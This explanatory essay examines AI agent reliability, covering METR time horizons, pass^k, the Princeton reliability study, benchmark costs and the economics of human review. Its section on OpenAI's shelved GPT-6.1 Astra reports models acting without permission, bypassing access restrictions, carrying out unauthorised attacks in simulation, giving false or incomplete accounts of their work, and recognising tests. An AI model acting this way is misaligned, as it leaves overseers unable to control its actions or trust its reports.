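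Both the human and the machine curves may be misleading about how risk changes within a task. Suppose an agent's risk is constant in every task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent will complete 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour ones. If all tasks carried the same risk, 45% at four hours would imply only 4% at 16. The success rate falls more slowly in the mixed case because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving mainly easy ones. In the totals, this looks the same as risk falling as a task goes on. Differences in ability among the people METR timed would have the same effect.

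Tasks do seem to differ this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks and failed on every attempt at another third, where voting would not have helped. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

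Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's and Hamilton's can't rule out a risk of failure that stays constant, or even rises, within each task. Zhao also found no evidence of falling risk in repeated attempts at the same tasks, which contain more information. For five leading models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise. That finding depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and in the newer data it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. Even a real rise might mean that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest, not that agents get worse as they work. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

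### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%. It says this would require many more tasks, all very short, and that the results would be more sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method. By the rule of three, showing a 99% success rate at a single task length takes about 300 independent attempts with no failures. METR has about 230 tasks across all lengths, from one second to 30 hours, and repeated attempts at one task are not independent evidence about others.

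METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at almost the same pace (every 207 and 204 days in the original paper). That is a reasonable first guess, but the evidence covers only 0.4 nines, from 50% (0.3 nines) to 80% (0.7 nines). Applying the trend to 99.9% (3 nines) means extrapolating it by another 2.3 nines.

Faulty tasks could make the trend at high success rates look worse than it is, as wrong labels do in other tests, because a bug in a task counts as the agent's failure in the fitted curve. Some failures on easy tasks are presumably real. In one of its alternative curves, METR capped every model's success rate at 99.5%, partly because research suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

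The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task under timed conditions, METR relies on expert estimates, 80% of which are within a factor of four. METR roughly calculates that correcting for these errors would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, though it can't rule out no change.

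Longer tasks are also not always harder for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for models hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If so, a steady doubling time for the horizon doesn't imply steady progress in reliability, and the calendar time needed for each extra nine will depend on task length.

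METR has warned since May 2026 that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

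### Agents that recover

Compounding is so severe because the formula treats every error as final. Real agents can run a program, see that it crashes and fix it. If an agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm, its failure rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to

$$(1-p)(1-r)$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine tenths of its errors can therefore go as far as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Improving recovery is another way to gain a nine per step, and agents have already become better at it. When METR's researchers read samples of failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model, they found that the newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it.

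Whether an agent can recover from a mistake depends on the job as well as the agent. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the benchmark, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. An agent that learns by trial and error in a test environment may do much worse on a job where its first wrong action sends a payment or deletes a customer's records.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that horizons are also growing more slowly in ordinary work. He reports that the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Slower growth would lengthen the time per nine in proportion. If horizons on such work doubled once a year, each nine would take more than three years even under Ord's original model.

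## Are AI agents becoming more reliable?

A time horizon averages over many tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent that completes a task today will complete it again tomorrow. Researchers test this by giving an agent the same task several times. Agents succeed much more often than they did in 2024, but even the newest ones often fail a task they completed on an earlier attempt. To test the march of nines, we also need to know whether failure rates on fixed tasks are falling by a constant factor each year, because each new nine takes the same amount of time only if they are.

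### Steady failures and random ones

Three hypothetical agents attempt the same 100 tasks many times, and each succeeds on 90% of attempts. The random agent has a 90% chance of completing any task. The steady agent always completes the same 90 tasks and never completes the other ten. The mixed agent always completes the same 80 tasks and has an even chance of completing each of the other 20.

Their average success is identical, but they differ in pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds on task *t* with probability $p_t$, then over *T* tasks

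$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the probability of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts.

| | Random agent | Steady agent | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All 5 attempts succeed (pass^5) | 59% | 90% | 81% |
| All 10 attempts succeed (pass^10) | 35% | 90% | 80% |
| At least 1 of 10 succeeds (pass@10) | nearly 100% | 90% | nearly 100% |

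A company that uses the steady agent can learn which ten tasks to give to a person and rely on the agent for the rest. Voting wouldn't help with those ten. Nobody can predict which of the random agent's attempts will fail, but voting or a good checker would remove most of the failures.

Real agents fail every time on some tasks and only sometimes on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports results for GPT-5 running in Agent S3, software that lets a model operate a computer. In ten attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only 36%. So it completed about 42% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and never completed the remaining 22%. Some of this variation came from instructions that an agent could reasonably interpret in more than one way.

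### The Princeton study

The most detailed measurements come from Princeton University. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

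Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, it asked the agent how confident it was, and it used another model, GPT-4o, to check the record of the agent's actions for broken rules. These runs produced twelve metrics in four groups. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard.

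| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 0.43 | 0.84 |
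| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that could do | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Since the preprint, the team has added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored no higher for reliability on GAIA than their predecessors.

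The separate metrics are more informative than the average. Agents coped well with broken tools, and eight of the 15 lost no measurable accuracy. Unlike most software, they had more trouble with reworded instructions, losing between 4% and 24% of their accuracy.

Agents have also become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not much better at recognizing which attempts have failed. The team measured the second ability by calculating how often an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure, where 0.5 is chance. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, which succeeded 80% of the time, scored 0.54. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to raise their accuracy by setting aside the tasks they were least sure of. Most agents therefore can't yet gain nines just by abstaining, at least if they rely on their own stated confidence.

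### What the index measures

Agents may still be gaining nines even though their reliability score is flat, because the score doesn't measure how often they fail. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which they take to concern the nature of those failures. They designed the reliability metrics so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise the scores, and settled the list before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice.

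Two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with if one fails on a fixed set of tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. The classical engineering measure of reliability is the probability of running without failure for a stated period. It needs an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these exist yet for agents.

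The consequences are clearest in outcome consistency. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the score is

$$C = (2p-1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an outcome consistency of 0.64, the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time. If an agent improves from 10% to 50%, its score falls to zero. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for an agent that succeeds 66.5% of the time. The weaker agent scores higher mainly because it fails so consistently.

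Even above 90%, another nine barely raises the index. An agent that goes from 90% to 99% on every task raises its outcome consistency from 0.64 to 0.96, but outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the index, so the index rises by less than 0.04. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.004. Better predictability would add a little more in each case.

An agent that never failed could still score below 1, because the index also depends on whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order and uses the same resources each time. The agent with the highest reliability score, 0.87, currently fails on a quarter of attempts. If it stopped failing but its actions and resource use varied as much as they do now, its score would rise only to 0.96.

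The index isn't fully independent of accuracy either. The two have a correlation of about 0.9 across the 15 agents on the dashboard, probably mainly because the index uses the Brier score to measure predictability. This score is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always claims 90% confidence scores 0.35 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, although in neither case does its confidence help predict which tasks it will fail. Predictability accounts for about two thirds of the difference in the index between the six most accurate agents and the six least accurate.

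A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public peer review, strongly recommends the paper but criticises other parts of the design. The reviewer objects that equal weights suit few real uses. A bank, for example, would care much more about harmful errors than about variable running costs. The reviewer also asks whether the metrics overlap, which would make the average count one property twice. The overlap between consistency and predictability seems limited, since their correlation on the dashboard is only about 0.4. Another objection is that an AI judge rates how harmful the agents' mistakes are, and nobody has fully established how reliable the judge is.

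The Princeton team has corrected errors in its work. Its first formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed at all, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The team also closed three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies of the benchmark online. During the same audit, it found that agents had been failing every task with an Excel file because the test software lacked a component. Such a fault lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, since every run fails.

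### τ-bench scores since 2024

Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench and pass^k in 2024. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of their tasks, and its pass^8 on the online-shop tasks was below 25%. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open method for training language models. Its model succeeds on 84% to 93% of attempts at τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, depending on the area (airline, retail or telecoms). If the tasks were the same, the failure rate would have fallen from over 50% to between 7% and 16%, a gain of at least half a nine.

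The tasks have changed, and so have the simulated customers. Another language model plays the customer, and the choice of model affects the agent's score. In *Rufus-Air*, GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% on the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer and 80.7% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. The agent was identical in both tests, but its failure rate more than halved, a gain of 0.35 of a nine. Every model scored highest in every area with Sonnet 5 as the customer. A newer paper may therefore report higher scores only because it used a newer simulated customer.

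The benchmark's tasks also keep changing. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, repaired invalid tasks from the original before testing recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Such repairs improve the benchmark but mean that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The scores since 2024 leave little doubt that agents have improved at customer service, but they don't give a usable rate of improvement in nines.

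### Repeated runs on newer agents

Benchmarks now commonly repeat each task. *VitaBench* (2025), for example, reports both pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) and pass^4 (success in all four). *T1-Bench* (2026) tested 12 models on tasks from several everyday service areas. The best, Gemma 4 31B, completed 61% of tasks at least once and 41% every time. It is a fairly small open model, but it did better than GPT-5.4 and all the Claude models tested.

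The newest models behave similarly on harder work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests agents on programming tasks that experts wrote for unfamiliar code, with five runs per task.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that earned full credit | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 36 | 47 |
| Tasks with full credit on all five runs | 15 | 9 |
| Share of the tasks it ever completed that it completed every time | 42% | 19% |

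Opus 5.5 has the higher average and is the better choice for someone who can run several attempts and check them, but Astra is better for someone who gets only one attempt. The two leading models therefore differ substantially in steadiness despite having nearly the same average, which supports the Princeton team's argument that a single success rate leaves out useful information.

An agent can have a stable benchmark score and still perform inconsistently on the same task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 varied more from run to run on individual tasks than any other model, but its total score was the most stable because good runs on some tasks offset bad runs on others.

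Single recorded runs also tend to overstate an agent's reliability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses five runs of each task to check 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 68 cases, including 21 of Fable 5.1's 43 passes, the result moved into a different score band between runs. For every model, the recorded pass was better on average than the other runs. Some of that difference comes from selection, since a set containing only successes will include a few lucky ones. A company that chooses an agent after one impressive trial makes the same selection.

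### Paying more

If extra computing made agents more reliable, customers could pay for the missing nines. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 jobs in running computer systems, such as recovering a database or removing a dead server. Each of 18 combinations of model and agent software made 36 attempts, three at each job.

The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, earned 89.2% of the available credit but finished the job perfectly on only 77.8% of attempts. Much of the difference came from work that a quick test would miss. Across all the agents, 91.5% of checks that the system worked again passed, compared with 80.9% of checks that the repair lasted and 38.9% of checks that the agent had cleaned up. The cleanup figure comes from just two jobs, but by these measures the same agents have about one nine of reliability at restoring the service and 0.2 of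 a nine at cleaning up properly.

Cost was a poor guide to dependability.

| Model | Cost of all 36 attempts | Perfect attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5 | $0.82 | 39% |
| Grok 4.5 | $15.47 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $57.82 | 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $193.93 | 64% |

The cheapest agents were unreliable, so spending a little more helped. But the most expensive agent did worse than one that cost less than a tenth as much. Gao and colleagues note that a long run can mean repeated failed attempts rather than progress. One attempt at a job took 1,630 steps and about 60 million input tokens. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) points to a similar result on Terminal-Bench, where longer runs and more tokens didn't steadily raise success.

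These comparisons show that a large bill is no evidence of careful work. But they mix different models, and agents may use more tokens when a job is going badly. They therefore don't show what would happen if one agent had a larger budget for voting or checking, which can add nines when errors are independent.

### Agents at work

People who use agents in their jobs also treat reliability as unsolved. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build or run agents. 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Builders named reliability their biggest development problem.

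A ten-step limit matches the interval between checks calculated earlier for an agent with two nines of reliability per step, but teams may also keep runs short to save money or make them easier to follow. Ordinary users also worry about reliability. According to Rabanser and colleagues, Anthropic surveyed more than 80,000 people around the world, who mentioned unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

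Surveys like these describe attitudes and habits at one moment, and people may notice failures more as they give agents more important work. A company test from 2026 comes closer to measuring failures in business use. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) describes more than 75,000 runs by 18 models on about 1,000 private business tasks. The best model reliably completed about half of the tasks. De la Gueronniere reports that the failures were stable and that leading models shared them, so voting across runs or models would do little to correct them. His employer, Toloka, runs the benchmark commercially, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

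If he is right, business agents are closer to the steady agent than to the random one. They differ from the computer-use agent, which succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 42% of its tasks. The type of work may explain the difference, since an agent that misunderstands a company rule, or has learned a legal rule wrongly, makes the same mistake each time, while a changing screen leaves more room for chance errors.

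### Are failures falling by constant factors?

Rabanser and colleagues expect the equal-work rule to hold for agents, with each tenfold cut in unreliability about as hard as the last. They therefore reject a straight-line forecast of their reliability score, which they calculate would reach 100% in three years. They give no data on the work behind each step. They also measure unreliability as one minus their score, which isn't a failure rate and needn't reach zero even for an agent that never fails.

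The dashboard's accuracy figures are more useful for counting nines. The least accurate agent fails 83% of the time and the most accurate fails 20%, a difference of 0.6 of a nine. If these agents came from opposite ends of the 24 months, the pace was about 0.3 of a nine a year, slower than Karpathy remembered from Tesla.

Rule-breaking seems to have fallen further than ordinary failures. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found violations in about 14% of tasks for the six least accurate agents and 3% for the six most accurate, a difference of 0.6 of a nine. Ordinary failures fell from 65% to 25% between the same groups, or 0.4 of a nine. The safety figures depend on the AI judge, but they suggest that agents can improve faster on one kind of failure than on average. The reliability index excludes these figures because its designers didn't want an average to hide rare disasters.

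InfraBench allows a cleaner comparison of successive models, because each pair below used the same agent software on the same 12 jobs.

| Older and newer model | Imperfect attempts, out of 36 | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | 23 to 13 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code to Kimi K3 | 16 to 12 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 13 to 10 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash | 13 to 12 | 0.03 |

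All four newer models failed less often, but only the Sonnet improvement is clearly too large to be luck. Two models per series are too few to show whether failure rates are falling by a constant factor or whether the gains are speeding up or slowing down. METR's time horizons have grown steadily over a much longer period, but they come from a curve fitted to tasks of different lengths rather than from counts of failures at the same tasks.

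These results also lie mostly below one nine. A proper test would follow agents from 10% failures to 1% and then to 0.1%, keeping the tasks, the simulated customers and the scoring the same. The Princeton team's 26 airline tasks are far too few for that. By the rule applied earlier to demonstrations, completing all 26 would show only that an agent's failure rate on such tasks was below about 11%. To confirm a rate of 0.1%, an agent would have to complete about 3,000 different tasks without a failure. Toloka's set of about 1,000 tasks is the largest here, and the best model tested on it still fails to complete half of them reliably.

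## How many nines a job needs, and what follows for AI forecasts

The agents in these tests mostly have about one nine of reliability or less. Whether they are close to working unsupervised or many years away depends on how many nines the job needs. That number depends on how much damage a failure does, whether anyone catches it, whether anyone can undo it, and how often people fail at the same job. The march of nines assumes that unsupervised work needs several nines, but some jobs may need fewer.

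### What one more nine is worth

In *Embracing Risk*, Google calculates the value of an extra nine for a service with $1 million in revenue, where every request is worth the same amount. Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% saves 0.09% of requests, which are worth $900. If the extra nine costs more than that, it isn't worth adding.

By the same arithmetic, the next nine is worth $90 and the one after it $9. If failing at everything would cost *L*, cutting the failure rate from *f* to *f*/10 is worth

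$$L\left(f - \frac{f}{10}\right) = 0.9fL$$

Even if every nine takes the same work, eventually the next one isn't worth buying. With equal work per nine, a job justifies one more nine if its failures become ten times as costly. If each nine costs ten times as much as the last, failures have to become a hundred times as costly. People who believe costs rise steeply should therefore expect companies to settle for fewer nines and wait longer for them.

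The $900 counts only lost revenue, which measures the harm of failure better in advertising than in most jobs. Google also describes an app that stores people's contacts. Engineers can fix an occasional missing profile picture while the app keeps running, but they may have to take the whole service down if it shows one user's private contacts to another. The app can therefore need two nines for showing pictures and many more for keeping contacts private.

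Customers may not notice an extra nine. Google measured typical error rates of 0.01% to 1% on internet connections, so customers can't distinguish a service that fails less often than their connection from a perfect one. Similarly, in office work, an agent that processes application forms gains little from a fourth nine if applicants fill in 1% of the forms wrongly.

### An agent with a reviewer, or a person alone

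Suppose an insurer needs to assess claims. A person takes an hour over each one, costs $60 and gets 2% wrong. An agent costs $2 a claim and gets 10% wrong. A reviewer can spend 15 minutes, or $15, on each of the agent's claims, catch 80% of the mistakes and redo those claims by hand, with the usual 2% error rate. These figures are invented. If a mistake that nobody catches costs *H* dollars, the average cost of a claim is

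- $60 + 0.02H$ for the person alone,
- $2 + 0.1H$ for the agent alone,
- $21.80 + 0.0216H$ for the agent with a reviewer.

| Cost of an uncaught mistake | Person alone | Agent alone, 90% right | Same agent with a reviewer | Agent alone, 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $62 | $12 | $24 | $3 |
| $1,000 | $80 | $102 | $43 | $12 |
| $10,000 | $260 | $1,002 | $238 | $102 |
| $100,000 | $2,060 | $10,002 | $2,182 | $1,002 |

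With the 90% agent, the insurer's cheapest option is to skip the review when a mistake costs less than about $250, and to pay for it when a mistake costs between $250 and about $24,000. Above that, a person working alone is cheapest. An agent with one nine can therefore do two thirds of the labour on most claims, long before it is reliable enough to handle expensive ones unsupervised.

A second nine raises the threshold at which a reviewer is worth paying to about $2,000, and a third raises it to about $19,000. Each nine makes another range of jobs practical to automate, so automation can spread gradually before the last nine is reached. High-stakes work does need several nines before it can go unsupervised, as the march of nines implies, but a great deal of useful work needs fewer.

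These results depend heavily on the reviewer. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, the person working alone becomes the cheapest option at about $1,300 instead of $24,000. Better agents may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, Karpathy says coding agents' errors have changed from simple syntax errors, which a computer detects immediately, to subtle conceptual ones. If an agent halves its mistakes but the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, the same number of mistakes get through.

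Being able to undo a mistake can matter as much as catching it. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and one action in 50 is irreversible. A mistake costs $10,000 if nobody can undo it and $10 otherwise, so the average loss is $2.10 per action. If a person approves every irreversible action and catches 90% of the mistakes, the loss falls to $0.30. That is nearly as good as gaining a full nine, and the person reviews only 2% of the actions.

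OpenAI recommends something similar for its GPT-6.2 Astra model. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the company suggests telling the model to carry on when it can make a reasonable, reversible assumption, and to check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive. This works only if the model correctly identifies irreversible actions and stops before taking them.

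The reliability a job needs also depends on how well people do it. If the insurer's staff got 10% of claims wrong, the 90% agent could replace them without adding any mistakes. In a job where people make one serious mistake in a million attempts, an agent with four nines would make them a hundred times as often.

### Why people may demand more of machines

On this reasoning, a company or regulator should accept a machine as soon as it does less harm than the person it replaces. The public often wants a higher standard, and has some good reasons.

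Copies of an AI agent share its faults, so their errors can arrive together. Google notes that a steady trickle of failures and an occasional complete outage can produce the same number of errors but affect a business very differently. A thousand clerks will misread a new tax rule in different ways and at different times, so colleagues can correct the mistakes as they arise, whereas a thousand copies of an agent may all misread it the same way on the same morning, producing more errors than the available staff can correct.

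The comparison with an average person can also mislead. A careful driver who switches to a machine that is only slightly safer than the average driver may be less safe as a result. And because a new system has a short record, its true failure rate may be higher than the observed rate, so people may reasonably ask for a margin of safety.

Karpathy also told Patel that forecasts should allow for the law, insurance and what society thinks of the technology. He asked what the equivalent would be of the prank in which people stop a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it.

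But higher standards can cause harm by delaying the use of machines that already make fewer mistakes than people. Requiring a machine to be ten times as reliable as people adds a nine, which would take 20 to 30 months at the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla. If people make 1,000 harmful mistakes a year in some job and a machine would already make 500, waiting two years leads to 1,000 more mistakes than using the machine now.

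### Popular assistants and unsupervised work

People find chat and coding assistants worth using even when they have to check the answers, so the popularity of these tools is weak evidence that anyone could stop checking.

In his own work, for example, Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and by December agents were writing about 80% of it. But as The Decoder reports, he advised anyone working on code that matters to "watch them like a hawk". He complained that agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and rarely asked for clarification. He wanted to keep using them anyway, and said the main benefit was being able to take on projects that had not been worth the effort before.

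Revenue is also an indirect measure. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to reach the output of the whole world in 2028 if that pace continued. He considers this and other recent evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggle with complicated real-world tasks. People are trying to measure how far models fall short on such tasks through experiments such as a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A company can pay a lot for agents that work under supervision, so rising sales don't show how large the shortfall is.

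### Is driving a fair model for software?

In the October 2025 interview, Patel suggested several reasons why agents might not take as long to develop as self-driving cars. The first was that self-driving teams spent much of their time on perception and common sense, which agent developers now get from language models. Moving an agent into a new occupation might then be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced. He said models still had many gaps and did not generalise automatically, though he agreed they were becoming more general.

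Even if Patel is right, getting the first of five nines without any work saves only a fifth of the total if every nine takes equal work, and almost nothing if each takes ten times as much as the last. General models would save much more work if they also made the later nines easier to reach, as neural networks did for face recognition. Agents' patchy results on business tasks suggest that general models haven't done this yet.

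Patel also pointed out that running another copy of a model costs much less than building another car. Karpathy agreed and said anything digital was "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. Cheap copies let a reliable product spread quickly and let a company test it on many tasks at once, but they don't make an unreliable product safe to use.

The last difference was speed. A car has to react almost instantly, so it can run only a fairly small model, while an agent doing office work can use a large one and take its time. Karpathy roughly agreed, though he expected the computing needed for so many users to impose some limit. Speed may matter most for the later nines, because an agent with time to spare can take a majority vote over several attempts, check its work or wait for a person.

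Karpathy defended the comparison by pointing to how much damage bad code can do. Patel had repeated the usual argument that a human driver makes a mistake only every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and that it would be much harder to release a coding agent held to that standard. (The two figures don't agree, since someone driving 15,000 miles a year would take about 27 years to cover 400,000 miles.) Karpathy replied that breaking some important system once in seven years would be very easy to do.

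An agent also codes much faster than a person. If it works 50 times as fast as a programmer and fails equally often per line, it will break something important every seven weeks instead of every seven years. To fail as rarely as the programmer, it would need another 1.7 nines per line. But the company would also get 50 times as much software, so it might accept more frequent failures unless a single one could ruin the company.

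Karpathy added that driving is only one of thousands of things people do, and that software is much broader. That makes it harder to automate all software work, but a company can begin with the tasks an agent already handles well, as Waymo began in the suburbs of Phoenix. Programmers can also test a change before releasing it, try it on a few users and withdraw it if it goes wrong, though none of this helps once private data has leaked. Driving is therefore a fairly good model for agents that make irreversible changes to important systems, but a poor one for agents whose work someone can check later.

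### What Karpathy has said since

In the interview, Karpathy was objecting to AI forecasts that he thought were much too fast. He told Patel that he doubted companies were building too much computing capacity, because he expected huge demand for it. Some people still took the interview as a verdict on the whole industry. According to Fortune (2025), one technology executive wrote that if it didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

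Karpathy's "decade of agents" also referred to an agent that a company could hire like an employee or an intern, which is more demanding than a useful coding tool (Willison, 2025). In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thezvi agreed that calling 2025 the year of the agent was at least premature, though he thought the claim defensible for coding.

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within about two months. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work". Early in 2026 he wrote that they had barely worked before December but now did, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. He gave the example of an agent that built a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, which he said would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He still thought agents needed human judgement and oversight.

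In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to work on using its Claude models to speed up the early stage of training new ones (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). He has since had access to tools that few outsiders can try, but his employer sells agents, which is a reason to treat his enthusiasm with some caution.

By October 2026 he described a wide gap between users. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his view that a few people could finish in weeks what used to take experts years, while most professionals benefited only modestly. He worried that people couldn't keep up with the output. Mathematicians, for example, might spend a long time going through 722 manuscripts that an AI model had produced.

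He doesn't replace the decade with a new estimate in any of these statements. His reversal makes the original figure less persuasive, because he had based it on intuition, and by December he had to correct his October intuition about agents. But he could believe, without contradiction, that coding agents have become extremely useful and that an AI employee is still years away. His recent worry about review also supports part of the march of nines, since people need to read everything agents produce only while they can't rely on it.

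### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows how unreliability can delay a capable system. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026, but announced on September 28 that it would not. Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

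Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, GPT-6.1 sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had done. It was also less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

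The trade-off arises when an agent runs into an access restriction, such as a file it has no permission to open. If the agent gives up, it fails the task. A more persistent agent may get around the restriction and complete the task, which breaks a rule but raises its success rate, so a single count of nines would record this as progress.

Different tests can even rank the same two models in opposite orders for safety. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, although OpenAI's own tests had found Astra better at staying within its limits.

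OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the model its most capable for complex professional work. OpenAI's safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rated it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which makes a reviewer's job harder. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its test results may be less reliable for predicting how it behaves in normal use.

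Concerns about reliability therefore delayed this line of models by seven weeks, not years. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have gained a nine in that time. By its own account, GPT-6.2 was more capable than the September model and about as well aligned, so the delay mostly brought alignment back to its earlier level. That means we can't use the delay to estimate how long a nine takes.

### Does the argument rule out a rapid acceleration?

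Karpathy used the march of nines to argue for a slow forecast. But equal work per nine implies slow progress only if teams keep working at about the same pace. Suppose an agent needs four more nines, and each would take a team two years at its present pace, for a total of eight years. If AI tools double the team's pace every year, the four nines take only 2.7 years.

AI companies say that the supply is already growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, and Karpathy has complained that agents write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. Still, even a much smaller increase would matter if it continued.

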